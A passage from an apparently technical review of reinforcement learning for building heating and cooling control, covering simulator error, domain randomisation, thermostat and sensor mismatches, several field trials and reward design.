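Adding outdoor temperature, sunshine and the room's recent history to the model reduces the problem, because the program can then compare similar afternoons. The problem remains when something unmeasured, such as a crowd, raises both the temperature and the valve opening. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* notes that terms multiplying water flow by room temperature need special care in such data. A direct fix is to vary the valve opening independently of the temperature, as Hu and colleagues did with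 airflow.

A model can still get the effect of an action wrong even when its training data include deliberate variation. In *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Guo, Fu and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a one-room building in Chicago in place of a real building. They fitted simpler models to its data, trained policies in those models and then tested the policies in the detailed simulation. One of the simpler models used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Its month of training data included two weeks of random fan speeds, and its typical error on a test day was 0.94 °C.

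The model underestimated the room temperature at low fan speeds. The policy learned to turn the fan down because the modelled room stayed below its upper temperature limit, but the room in the detailed model became very hot. Guo and colleagues extended the training data to three months and repeated the test with random fan speeds. The LightGBM model now had the smallest average error of the three simpler models, 1.56 °C, but its largest error was 14.7 °C. A network of three thermal resistances and two capacities had a larger average error, 2.18 °C, but was never off by more than 5.7 °C. A neural network was off by as much as 25 °C.

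In their best runs, policies trained in the simpler models improved on the rule-based controller's reward by 7 to 14%, compared with 29.5% for a policy trained directly in the detailed simulation. Model error therefore eliminated at least half of the possible gain. The best of the simpler-model results, 14.4%, came from LightGBM, but the policies from both data-driven models were highly unstable and earned much lower rewards on average. An engineer could not test every policy in a real building to find a good one. The simulator that Ali and colleagues trained on hotel data also failed, and that case is discussed with the methods for evaluating a controller before deployment.

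A partial safeguard is to build the known direction of cause and effect into the model. Besides their simulator, Goldfeder and colleagues offer a neural network with parameters constrained so that more heating always raises the predicted temperature and more cooling always lowers it. They also test models by applying inputs from −4 to +4 kW and counting responses that go the wrong way. The constraint prevents the model from predicting that a cooling valve will heat the room, but it doesn't ensure that the model predicts the right amount of cooling.

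### A room that loses 30% more heat than its model

This example shows what happens when a model gets the sign of an effect right but its size wrong. A room is at 20 °C, the outside air is at −5 °C, and the room gains no heat from sun or people. The room's heat capacity is 5 kWh per degree, and the model uses a heat loss of 0.20 kW per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. According to the model, holding the temperature takes 0.20 × 25 = 5 kW.

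Suppose the true heat loss is 30% higher, 0.26 kW per degree. The room loses 6.5 kW and receives 5, so at first it cools by

(5 − 6.5) / 5 = −0.3 °C per hour

The room loses heat more slowly as it cools. If the heater stays at 5 kW, the temperature settles where heat loss equals the heater's output, at −5 + 5/0.26 = 14.2 °C. Getting close to that takes days, and after 24 hours the room is at about 16 °C.

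This happens only if nobody looks at the thermometer. Suppose instead that the controller measures the temperature every hour and uses the same wrong model to choose the power that should bring the room back to 20 °C within the next hour:

Q = 5 × (20 − T) + 0.20 × (T + 5)

The 5 in the formula is the heat capacity divided by one hour. When the room has cooled to 19.7 °C, the formula gives 1.5 + 4.9 = 6.4 kW, almost exactly what the real room loses at that temperature. So the room settles at about 19.7 °C instead of 14.2 °C, even though the controller's model is never corrected. Each measurement cancels the error that has built up since the last one, leaving only one hour's drift, which an integral term would also remove.

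An RL policy has the same protection if its observations include the current temperature and it has learned to heat more when the room is cold. A policy that only chooses a thermostat setpoint is protected by the thermostat's own feedback loop. In both cases the heater must have spare capacity. If the engineers had used the model to size the heater and installed a 6 kW unit, the room would fall to 18 °C under any controller.

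Feedback responds to errors only after they appear, so it helps much less with decisions that depend on the future. The table compares the model with the real room for several such decisions, assuming a 10 kW heater.

| Quantity, with −5 °C outside | Model | Real room |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to hold 20 °C for a day | 120 kWh | 156 kWh |
| Time to heat from 16 °C to 20 °C at full power | 3.7 hours | 5.0 hours |
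| Temperature two hours after switching off at 20 °C | 18.1 °C | 17.5 °C |

If people arrive at eight, a policy trained on the model starts the heater at about 4:15. The room has reached only 19.1 °C by eight and doesn't reach 20 °C until about 9:15. Measuring the temperature at six would reveal the delay, but the heater is already at full power and can't make up the lost time. Similarly, an owner who promises the grid operator a two-hour pause in heating, provided no room falls below 18 °C, will have to either end the pause early or let a room get colder than that. A forecast of the next day's energy use will be 36 kWh too low, no matter how steady the temperature is.

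A controller can learn from such mistakes if it updates its model. After a day at 20 °C, the recorded 6.5 kW gives the true heat loss, and the nightly refitting in the Indiana house could detect such an error. A policy with parameters fixed after training will be late again the next cold morning, unless it was trained to infer the heat loss from the room's recent behaviour.

### Two rooms that stayed comfortable

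*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) reports an experiment close to this example. Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard made four EnergyPlus models of one residential test house, varying insulation and air leakage so that heat loss differed by roughly 30% from one model to the next. They trained agents offline in each model with deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, and then ran the agents in the actual house.

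All the agents kept the indoor temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint, both in simulation and in the house. The house had more thermal mass than any of the models assumed, so the agents also coped with an error that the researchers had not planned. This is good evidence that training for basic temperature control doesn't need a precisely calibrated model. But an agent with the 0.3 °C offset in the example could also stay within 1 °C of the setpoint, and the finding doesn't cover energy use or cost. Because the agents learned different strategies from the different models, their energy use may well have differed. The researchers caution that accuracy may matter more for demand response or for shifting energy use to cheaper hours.

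Silvestri and colleagues tested a policy in a 23 m² office in the NEST research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Every five minutes, the policy set the valve that controls the flow of chilled water through pipes in the concrete ceiling. Its task was to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C during working hours while using little energy.

The team fitted four thermal networks of increasing detail to two weeks of records from the old controller and tested them on another week. The most detailed network fitted the training weeks best, with a typical error of 0.30 °C, but a simpler one had a smaller error on the test week (0.59 °C against 0.62 °C), and the team trained the policy in that one. None of the four reproduced the late-afternoon temperature peaks, which probably came from lights, equipment and other heat sources that nobody measured.

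In simulation, the policy used 15% less energy than the best of three rule-based controllers, and its temperature violations were 20 to 26% smaller than theirs. An idealised MPC controller held the temperature about equally well with much less energy, a gap of about 29%. No real MPC could perform as well, because the idealised controller had perfect forecasts and planned with the same equations that the simulator used, so its model matched the simulated building exactly.

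In the office, two successive versions of the policy reduced temperature violations by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller, while using about the same energy on average. Violations fell much more than in simulation, but the energy saving mostly disappeared. Mismatch between the training model and the building could explain these differences, but so could the way the controllers were compared. The rule-based controller ran for only six days in June, while the policies ran in July and August. To correct for the weather, the team scaled each day's results by outdoor temperature and sunshine, so a violation on a day with half the average sun counts double. The later policy also had 750 W of cooling after the change in water temperature, while the rule-based controller had only 600 W.

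The policy still ran acceptably in an occupied room, even though it was trained in a very simple model. On 16 August the occupants opened a door to a cooler room and the temperature dropped sharply. The policy had no direct information about the door, but feedback from the thermometer was enough for it to close the valve. On the hottest afternoons it held the valve almost fully open, and the room still rose half a degree above the limit. Training in a perfect model would not have prevented this, because the valve could open little further.

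### A heating network that lost its savings

The controller that Lademann and colleagues studied had a harder task. It ran the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity. The network also has a gas boiler, a storage tank that the controller can charge and discharge, and a buffer tank that it can't control directly. Every three minutes, the controller chose which machines to run and whether to charge the storage. Good decisions depend on future heat demand and electricity prices, so the controller has to plan ahead, and feedback corrects this kind of planning poorly.

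The engineers trained the policy in a detailed physical simulator that included the plant's low-level control logic. They calibrated the simulator with plant data, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6% of measured electricity use and 5% of measured gas use. They then compared the policy with the existing rules over 90 simulated days and three days at the real plant.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, RL | Real plant, rules | Real plant, RL |
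|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions, g per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

The policy ran stably on the real plant, but an 18% cost saving in simulation became a cost increase of almost 4%. The shortfall in supply temperature and the total penalty in the reward were both more than three times as large as under the rules. Rewards can't be compared between simulation and the real plant because the periods differ in length. The policy still did slightly better than the rules on emissions, but on no other measure.

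Three days are too few to establish a cost difference of 0.3 cents, and the runs started from different storage temperatures. The comparison was otherwise better controlled than most field tests of HVAC control, because weather hardly affects this network and the team imposed the same heat demand and electricity use by the rest of the factory on both controllers. The difference between 1.1 and 3.5 K is hard to attribute to chance differences in starting conditions.

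Under the old rules, the simulator and the plant show the same temperature shortfall, 1.1 K. Under the policy, they differ by 2.6 K. A simulator can evidently match the plant well under the old rules and still mispredict how it behaves under a new policy. The policy may have taken the plant into states that the calibration data barely covered, though Lademann and colleagues don't identify the cause of the gap. Two-day totals that are accurate to within 5 or 6% can also hide errors in timing. If heat arrives an hour late, the daily gas total may still look correct even though the supply temperature was too low.

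Some of the policy's faults had nothing to do with mismatch. In both the simulator and the plant, it kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, left one heat and power unit off and ignored the changing electricity price. Lademann and colleagues blame missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later savings, none of which a perfect simulator would have fixed. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) have published data from the simulated and real experiments, including runs with MPC, in *Supplementary Material* for anyone looking for the remaining causes.

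The three field studies are consistent with the heat-loss example. Policies that controlled one room's temperature still worked in the building after training on a crude model, while the policy that had to schedule machines and storage did not keep its savings even after training on a detailed one. But the studies also differ in equipment, algorithm and length, so they support this explanation but do not prove it.

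### Training on many models

If engineers can't find the right model, they can train a policy on a wide range of wrong ones. In domain randomisation, the program draws new simulator parameters at the start of each training episode. The policy then has to earn a high average return over the whole range:

maximise over θ: E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, ξ is the simulator's parameters, p is the distribution ξ is drawn from, and J is the return the policy earns in the building simulated with ξ. For the heated room, each training winter might use a different heat loss between 0.15 and 0.30 kW per degree.

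The policy can't observe the heat loss. If it has no memory, it can only compromise, for instance by starting early every morning in case the room is leaky. A recurrent policy, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, can estimate the heat loss from past readings. If the room has been cooling by 0.3 °C an hour with the heater at 5 kW, it is probably leaky, and the policy can start the heater earlier the next morning.

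Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, varied 25 parameters covering the building, its heat pump and the gains of its feedback loop. If the range of variation is too narrow, the policy overfits to one building, and if it is too wide, training becomes unstable. Drawing each parameter independently can also produce impossible buildings. Boitel and Zhang therefore trained a second neural network to choose combinations, penalizing it for implausible heat pumps and for buildings that an ordinary controller couldn't keep comfortable.

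On the standard simulated zone, Boitel and Zhang's domain-randomised policy had a combined penalty for energy, discomfort and heat pump strain 8.7% higher than that of a policy trained for that zone alone. On a zone with different dynamics, its penalty was 51.4% lower than the specialised policy's. In this test, domain randomisation gave up a little performance in the expected building for a large gain in an unexpected one. The randomised policy's penalty on the changed zone was still 46.6% higher than that of MPC with an exact model of the zone. These results all come from simulation, and Boitel and Zhang leave tests in real buildings to future work.

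In a related approach described by Silvestri and colleagues, developers trained a controller called DeepValve in simplified simulations based on data from twenty buildings, then ran it in an occupied test room in Switzerland. The developers reported that it used 44% less energy than a rule-based controller, but Silvestri and colleagues object that the real-world test had no proper benchmark. The test shows that such a policy can operate in a room it did not train on, but it is much weaker evidence of the energy savings.

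Randomisation also covers only what the simulator can represent. If the equations leave out radiation, changing their parameters will not add it, and training may never include a wall warmed by the afternoon sun.

### Calibrating the simulator instead

The opposite approach is to make a simulator match one building more closely, with little enough work that it can be repeated for thousands of buildings. Goldfeder and colleagues' simulator divides each floor into a grid of small cells. At every step, it adds up the heat that a cell exchanges with its four neighbours and any heat from an air outlet, then converts the sum into a temperature change. One technician set it up from floor plans in less than three hours for a two-storey building in California with more than 170 HVAC devices.

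The team then used an optimiser to adjust the physical constants over 4,000 trials to match two July days of recorded temperatures. On the following day, which the optimiser had not used, the simulated temperatures were off by 0.56 °C on average over 24 hours, compared with 1.62 °C before calibration. After calibration, the simulated building was still too cold around its edges and too warm in parts of the interior, which suggests that the simulation moved heat too fast through the outer walls and too slowly between the rooms. Outside contributors have since added a radiation model.

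The test covers only three summer days, and it has the same limitation that the Darmstadt results exposed. The simulator replays the actions of the building's existing controller, so the average error of 0.56 °C measures how well it reproduces familiar operation. A new policy's actions could produce much larger errors. Repeating the test on a day when operators deliberately vary the setpoints would be more informative.

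Goldfeder and colleagues state that they have not deployed a trained policy in these buildings. A later benchmark, *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, by Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, also tested its agents only in simulation. The agents trained on two weeks in July and still beat the building's schedule in simulated weeks from August to November. But the schedule was easy to beat. When the team averaged an agent's actions into settings held constant for a whole week, those settings also outperformed the schedule, so RL was not needed for much of the gain.

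Policies trained in other calibrated simulators have run on real equipment, with mixed results in Dübendorf and Darmstadt. Lademann and colleagues now intend to try offline RL, partly to depend less on a simulator. *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) reports using online transfer learning in the same Dübendorf building. With this method, a transferred policy keeps learning on the real equipment and can correct for errors in its training model.

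## When the sensors and actuators differ from what the controller assumes

A controller that keeps learning on real equipment can correct a wrong model only if its records show what the equipment did, and often they don't. The controller may plan in kilowatts while the thermostat accepts only temperatures, or it may read one sensor while the equipment responds to another. These are interface mismatches, differences between the measurements and actions the controller assumes and those the equipment provides.

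RL models control as a Markov decision process, which contains an action a but does not specify whether a is a valve position, a power or a setpoint. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues therefore want anyone who adds a control algorithm to specify, for every loop, what it controls, which device it moves, and whether a larger signal opens or closes that device. They also describe a field installation where the valves could not hold the positions the controller chose, so the software varied how long each valve stayed open. Nobody measured the heat entering each room, so the software estimated it from the whole unit's heat output and the size of the room's inlet pipe.

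*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) compares 12 residential trials. Some controllers set equipment speeds or switched machines on and off, while others changed temperature or flow setpoints. Moving a policy from one kind of interface to another requires translating its commands, which can introduce errors.

### A perfect model behind a thermostat

The room from the previous section shows how much damage such a mismatch can do. It has a heat capacity of 5 kWh per degree and loses 0.20 kW per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and it is −5 °C outside. This time the controller's model uses these exact values. The target is 20 °C, and the controller's sensor gives the room's true average temperature.

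Suppose the room is at 19.5 °C. To reach 20 °C within an hour, the controller plans

Q = 5 × (20 − 19.5) + 0.20 × (19.5 + 5) = 2.5 + 4.9 = 7.4 kW

If the controller could set the heater's power directly, the room would reach its target temperature almost exactly. But the heater accepts only a temperature setpoint, so the software sends the planned temperature, 20 °C, to the thermostat. The room is at 19.5 °C, but the thermostat is on a warmer wall and already reads 20 °C, so the heater supplies only the 4.9 kW needed to keep the room at 19.5 °C. An hour later the room is no warmer, so the controller makes the same plan and the software sends 20 °C again.

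The room therefore stays half a degree too cold permanently. In the earlier example, a controller with a 30% error in its model ended up only 0.3 °C off target, because each new measurement led it to command more power. Here the controller also plans more power, but the increase is lost when the plan is converted into a setpoint.

Rounding causes a different error. Suppose the thermostat now reads correctly but accepts only half-degree steps, and the room is at 19.0 °C. A plan to reach 19.2 °C needs 5.8 kW, and a plan to reach 19.3 °C needs 6.3 kW. The software rounds 19.2 down to 19.0, so the heater delivers 4.8 kW, and it rounds 19.3 up to 19.5, so the heater delivers about 7.4 kW. Rounding therefore turns a 0.5 kW difference between the plans into a difference of more than 2.5 kW in the heat delivered. A plan to warm the room by 0.2 °C an hour would never begin, because its first step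 would be rounded back down to 19.0 °C.

### The Indiana house

Mulayim and colleagues encountered both problems in the Indiana house, a 208 m² detached home from the 1920s. It has an air-to-air heat pump, with electric resistance elements as backup in very cold weather. The backup is much less efficient, so a good controller avoids using it.

The team tested MPC and RL in different winters. MPC ran between 1 February and 30 March 2023, alternating with the baseline, in which the manufacturer's controls held a constant setpoint. RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The team kept only days on which one controller had run for at least 20 hours without communication problems. This left 23 days for MPC, 23 for RL, and 65 baseline days, which were all from the first winter. MPC and RL both had a target of 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

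Each controller planned how much electric power the heat pump and the backup should use, and what indoor temperature would result. The thermostat accepted commands over the internet, but only as temperatures in half-degree steps. The software therefore sent the next planned temperature, rounded to the nearest 0.5 °C, and relied on the manufacturer's controls to reach it. The heat capacity in the MPC model was 6.5 kWh per degree, so rounding alone could change the heat needed in an hour by up to 1.6 kWh.

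The sensors also differed. Both controllers read the temperature in the return-air duct, where air from the whole house mixes, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. That sensor had a coarser resolution, and the thermostat's switching margin (hysteresis) let the temperature drift a little before the heating responded. The thermostat often reached its setpoint and stopped the heating before the return air had reached the planned temperature. The house then used less energy than the RL policy had predicted.

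The team accepted these problems deliberately. The return-air sensor gave finer readings that represented the house better. Most smart thermostats accept setpoints over the internet, and this requires no change to the manufacturer's controls and doesn't void the warranty. Direct access to the compressor would have removed a source of error, but few homeowners could offer it.

### What the controller learned from the wrong records

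MPC used the same thermostat and sensors, but its model was fixed, so an hour of misleading data could not change it. Each night, the RL controller compared the temperatures its policy had planned with those the return-air sensor recorded, then adjusted its model's parameters to reduce the difference.

In the example room with the warm thermostat, the controller plans 7.4 kW and measures a steady temperature of 19.5 °C. If the program assumes that the heater delivered the planned power, it will calculate that the room loses 7.4/24.5 = 0.30 kW per degree. The model had the correct value, 0.20, before learning began. The next plan adds another 2.5 kW that the heater won't deliver, so a full refit after that raises the estimate to 0.40. More data of this kind make the model worse. A policy that weighs comfort against cost may then let the room get colder, because the model overestimates the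 cost of keeping it warm.

Something similar may have happened in Indiana. Over the month, the learned thermal resistance between the house and the outdoors fell from 1.07 to about 0.9 °C per kilowatt, implying that the house lost heat more easily. The effective solar area, which converts sunshine into heat gain, started near zero and became negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. Both changes lower the model's predicted temperature, as one would expect if the house received less heat than the policy had planned.

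Mulayim and colleagues offer two explanations for the implausible parameters. The first is the mismatch between planned and delivered power, together with the use of two temperature sensors. The second is that the controller never varied its actions to gain information, so ordinary operation taught it little. The first could produce the negative solar value directly. If the sun warmed the thermostat more than the return air, the heating would stop early on sunny days, and the records would show a cooler house in sunshine. This is a guess, and the published results can't separate this effect from that of the lack of variation.

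The RL controller's model was also weak before deployment. It was trained on a month of mostly constant setpoints, with the limitations described in the previous section, whereas MPC's data came from a month in which the occupants lowered the thermostat at night, so the temperature fell every evening and rose every morning. The RL model's hourly predictions had a typical error of 0.64 °C on validation data. Its initial thermal resistance to the outdoors was about half of MPC's 2.04, and it put the heavy parts of the house at 26 °C when the house was near 20 °C. These two errors partly cancel, because too much heat escapes through the modelled walls and too much comes back from the modelled floors and furniture.

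Varying the setpoints would have made the training data more informative about the house, but it would have spoiled the examples that the controller had to imitate to start safely. The team chose faithful imitation. They also rejected some model settings that gave smaller temperature errors, because those settings greatly underestimated how much the heating warms the house.

The controller also adjusted the weights in its internal cost function. On the first day, when it updated every two hours instead of every night, the weight on temperature rose from almost zero to about one after the house had become quite cold. The weight on backup heating stayed high, which makes sense. The weight on the heat pump's energy fell to zero, and the team has no clear explanation. Most parameters were still changing when the test ended.

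Despite these results, the controller never behaved erratically. Its model still represented the house as thermal resistances and a heat capacity, so wrong parameters could make its predictions wrong but not absurd. The controller learned to avoid expensive backup heating even though it modeled the sun's effect incorrectly.

### Commands that never arrived

The five interruptions of the RL test may also have corrupted its training data, because the controller could log a lost command as executed and then learn from it.

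Suppose the example room's sensors and heater work correctly, and each extra kilowatt-hour warms the room by 0.2 °C. Ten times in a day, the controller commands 2.5 kWh more than the room needs to hold its temperature, but the network loses two of the commands. The log shows 25 kWh of extra heat, but the room has warmed by 0.5 °C only eight times, or 4 °C in total. The program calculates 4/25 = 0.16 °C per kilowatt-hour, which underestimates the heater's effect by a fifth. Unlike random sensor noise, lost commands always lower the estimate, so averaging over more days won't remove the error if the network keeps losing the same share of commands.

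Mulayim and colleagues recommend a read-back check. After sending a setpoint, the software reads back the one the thermostat now holds and uses that hour for learning only if the two match. This takes little effort and would catch a lost command. It wouldn't catch the warm-wall problem, where the thermostat holds the correct setpoint of 20 °C but still delivers too little heat. For that, they suggest modelling the thermostat as a layer between the policy and the house. A controller with such a model could learn that a setpoint of 20.5 °C brings the room to 20 °C. Where a meter records the heat pump's electricity use, as in Indiana, a program can also learn from measured power instead of planned power.

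Connection failures also occurred in a commercial test building. Mulayim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of RL with two predictive controllers there, in which failures often came from API communication errors rather than the control algorithms.

### Savings in a colder house

The team compared energy use by fitting a straight line to each controller's daily totals:

E = β (x − x₀), so saving = 1 − β_controller / β_baseline

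E is the electricity used in a day, and β is how strongly E depends on the temperature measure x. The offset x₀ is the value of x at which heating falls to zero, and it is the same for all three controllers. The result depends heavily on which temperature measure is used for x.

With x as the average outdoor temperature, RL saved 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.4%) and MPC saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). With x as the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature, RL saved 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) and MPC saved 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%). The difference between RL and MPC is not statistically significant in either case (p = 0.80 and p = 0.25, respectively).

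The outdoor-temperature comparison makes a controller look more efficient if it keeps the house colder, because lowering the indoor temperature saves energy even if the equipment runs no better. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C under the baseline, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, compared with an average of 19.5 °C in the occupants' schedule.

The fitted lines allow a rough estimate of how much of the saving came from lower temperatures. In the temperature-difference comparison, heating falls to zero when the house is 9.76 °C warmer than outdoors, because sun, people and appliances supply the rest. For a day at 0 °C outside, the lines give:

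| | Baseline | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature, °C | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Energy at that temperature with baseline efficiency, kWh | 51.6 | 47.5 | 43.5 |
| Energy with the controller's own efficiency, kWh | 51.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| Saving from the lower temperature alone | – | 8% | 16% |
| Total saving | – | 18% | 23% |

On such a day, about two-thirds of RL's saving comes from a colder house, compared with less than half of MPC's. The share would be smaller in colder weather, when lowering the indoor temperature by a degree cuts heating by a smaller percentage. Some of the saving needs no advanced control. A thermostat programmed with the occupants' schedule would have lowered the baseline's average temperature from 19.9 to about 19.5 °C, saving roughly 4% at 0 °C outside.

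Comfort varied with indoor temperature. With clothing and activity assumed constant, the average predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) was 7.3% under the baseline, 9.9% under MPC and 13.5% under RL. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%. RL used 79.4 kWh on one cold day, compared with 85 kWh for MPC on a similar day and 92.9 kWh for the baseline, but it kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' schedule. RL did better on a milder day, when it raised the setpoint in two steps at 6 a.m. so that the heat pump could heat the house without backup.

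The occupants complained three times. One complaint came on the second day, when the house had cooled and the controller was adjusting quickly. The others came on 13 and 15 February, when it was −11 °C and 0 °C outside. The occupants were uncomfortable both times even though the measured temperature matched the scheduled setpoint of 18 °C.

Interface mismatch probably contributed to the cold, since the thermostat often stopped the heating early, but it can't be the whole explanation. MPC used the same thermostat and kept the house 0.8 °C warmer on average. MPC also re-tuned its weight on discomfort every 12 hours to keep PPD below 10%, while RL used a fixed weight that the team had chosen in simulation. The RL results come from a winter with no baseline days, and correcting for temperature doesn't account for wind, sunshine or changes in the household over two years. The 23 days also exclude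 the interruptions, so the savings apply only to periods when the controller's connections worked.

### Wet bathrooms and weak Wi-Fi

A controller that doesn't learn online avoids corrupted training data, but it still depends on its sensors and actuators. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*) ran such a controller in an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, it chose the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and which underfloor heating valves to open. It produced a number between 0 and 1 for each valve, but the valves could only be open or closed.

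Wi-Fi relays operated the valves. Installers usually put such valve controls in a metal box in the wall, which weakens the signal, and the relays sometimes lost their connection. A valve could then stay in the wrong position until the controller's next decision, half an hour later. The valves also took one to two minutes to move, but the simulator modeled them as moving instantly. Manjavacas and colleagues consider that delay negligible at half-hour intervals, but it would matter far more for a controller that acts every minute.

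The team had trained policies that used diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water entering the heat pump as inputs, then found that the house had no sensors for either. Inputs can't simply be removed from a trained neural network, so the team had to retrain the policies in the simulator.

Some sensors gave readings unlike those in training. Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed substantially from the weather file. Indoor humidity rose suddenly when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, which the simulated occupants had never done. Humidity was among the inputs that most affected the policy's choices, so a shower could in principle change how it heated the house. The team therefore added showers and the spread of moisture between rooms to its simulator, although an ordinary heating model would not need them.

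The deployed policy kept the rooms within their comfort ranges, except for brief overheating of less than 1 °C in one zone. The test had no baseline, so it doesn't show whether the policy saved energy.

### A battery that missed its setpoints

Even when a command reaches the equipment, it may not produce the expected result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Buildings* (2020), Prakash, Touzani and colleagues tested three of their own assumptions in FLEXLAB, an experimental facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their policy controlled a single-zone building with solar panels and a battery. Every 15 minutes, it set the temperature and flow of the supply air and the battery's charge or discharge rate.

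Researchers tested three of their assumptions. The first was that the random seed, the number that initialises training, would hardly matter after enough training. The second was that a small error in the training data would be harmless. To test this, they trained one policy with uncalibrated power figures for the supply fan, which typically accounted for only 8.5% of the building's load. In the tests of these first two assumptions, the altered policy and the original ran in shadow mode on the same live data. The third assumption was that equipment always reaches its setpoint. To test it, they ran the policy once with the real battery and once with a simulated battery that followed every command exactly.

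The table gives the average difference between the setpoints that each pair produced.

| What differed | Supply-air temperature, °C | Airflow, kg/s | Battery rate, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.28 | 0.060 | 163 |
| Fan data used in training | 3.87 | 0.082 | 189 |
| Real or ideal battery | 0.72 | 0.005 | 170 |

Only the battery test concerns interface mismatch, since the seed and fan data tests concern training. The air setpoints differed very little between the ideal and real batteries, but over 24 hours the building with the real battery had more than twice the energy costs. Shadow mode gives no costs for the other two tests, so the table can't show which assumption raised costs the most.

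The electricity tariff may explain how a modest battery error became so costly. The experiment assumed a price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, plus $1.20 between 4 and 9 p.m. If the battery stores one kilowatt-hour less than planned in the afternoon, the building has to buy that kilowatt-hour in the evening for $1.33, about ten times the normal price. Prakash and colleagues don't trace the extra cost this way, and a single day on one battery can't establish a typical figure. They recommend including the equipment's real behaviour in the training environment.

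### Choosing which actions to offer

Engineers can also create an interface mismatch themselves when they decide which actions a policy may take. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, wanted a policy to set the fan speed, the outdoor-air damper and the chilled-water temperature of a FLEXLAB test room. They used deep Q-learning, which has to compare the values of all possible actions. It therefore needs a finite list of them, and the list grows quickly:

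number of actions = levels of fan × levels of damper × levels of water temperature

Four fan speeds, four damper positions and three water temperatures already give 48 actions. Training with so many proved very difficult, so the team cut them to four for the real test. During the day, the damper could be 20% or 100% open and the water 6.7 or 10 °C, while the fan stayed at 30%.

The room was furnished as an office for six, with heated mannequins in place of people. The policy ran for nine days and a rule-based controller for 22. On days with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, the policy used an estimated 16.8% less energy, mainly by opening the damper to cool the room with outdoor air and by using warmer chilled water. The rule-based controller kept the damper at 20% during the day whatever the weather. A simple rule that opened it in cool weather might have achieved much of the saving.

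On hot days the policy had almost no advantage. One afternoon it kept the water at the higher temperature even though the room was getting too warm, and after an hour a separate safety routine lowered the water temperature. The policy could have chosen cold water itself, since that was one of its four actions. Guo and colleagues suspect that the causes were too few hot days in training, conditions that the simulator rarely produced, and unstable training. They also suggest that having only four actions may have kept the policy from learning how gradual changes affect the room.

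The team then used a simulator to compare deep Q-learning, which chose among all 48 actions, with deep deterministic policy gradient, whose network outputs a continuous value for each control. The continuous policy needed three outputs instead of 48 and learned a good strategy within about 40 training episodes, while deep Q-learning was unstable for the first 300. In the test month, the 48-action policy used 74% more energy than the continuous one, often because it kept the chilled water at 5 °C when warmer water would have been enough. Indoor humidity exceeded 60% for 17.4% of the occupied time under the 48-action policy, compared with 6.5% under the continuous policy. The two methods differ in more than their action lists, so the gap can't all be attributed to the choice of levels, and nobody has repeated the comparison in the real room.

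An engineer who doesn't know the equipment well can also choose a poor list of levels. Guo and colleagues imagine someone who doesn't know that a fan is oversized and limits the policy to speeds of 10, 40, 70 and 100%. If the room needs a speed between 10 and 30%, the policy will keep choosing 40% to avoid discomfort. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so running at 40% where 25% would do takes about four times the power. Similarly, if the best damper position is 60% and the nearest choices are 47 and 73%, the policy may keep switching between them.

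Continuous actions work only if the equipment accepts them. The Indiana controller planned continuous temperatures, which the thermostat rounded to half-degree steps, while the Madrid policy produced fractions for valves that could only open or close. A simulator with the same temperature steps or two-position valves would have exposed the policy to the rounding during training, when mistakes don't affect a real house.

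## Writing a reward for energy, comfort and equipment

Even with an accurate simulator and equipment that follows every command, a policy gets better only at what its reward measures, so the designers have to express everything they want from the plant in one number. In a building, they usually care about energy (measured in kilowatt-hours), discomfort (degrees), air quality (parts per million), peak demand (kilowatts) and equipment wear (compressor starts).

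### Prices for things with no common unit

Most designers use a weighted sum. A reward that covered all five concerns could look like this:

r = −(E + w_D · D + w_A · A + w_P · ΔP + w_S · S)

E is the energy the plant uses in a time step. D is discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort limits for one hour. A is the amount by which carbon dioxide exceeds its limit, ΔP is any increase in the month's peak demand, and S counts machine starts. Each weight sets how much extra energy the policy should use to avoid one unit of its term. If w_S is 0.2, the policy should use up to 0.2 kWh more to avoid one start.

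Some of these rates can be calculated from bills. Suppose a compressor costs $3,000 and lasts for 100,000 starts. Each start then costs 3 cents in wear, as much as 0.2 kWh of electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Many commercial tariffs also charge for the month's highest demand. Khabbazi and colleagues identify lowering that peak, known as peak shaving, as an emerging objective for advanced HVAC control.

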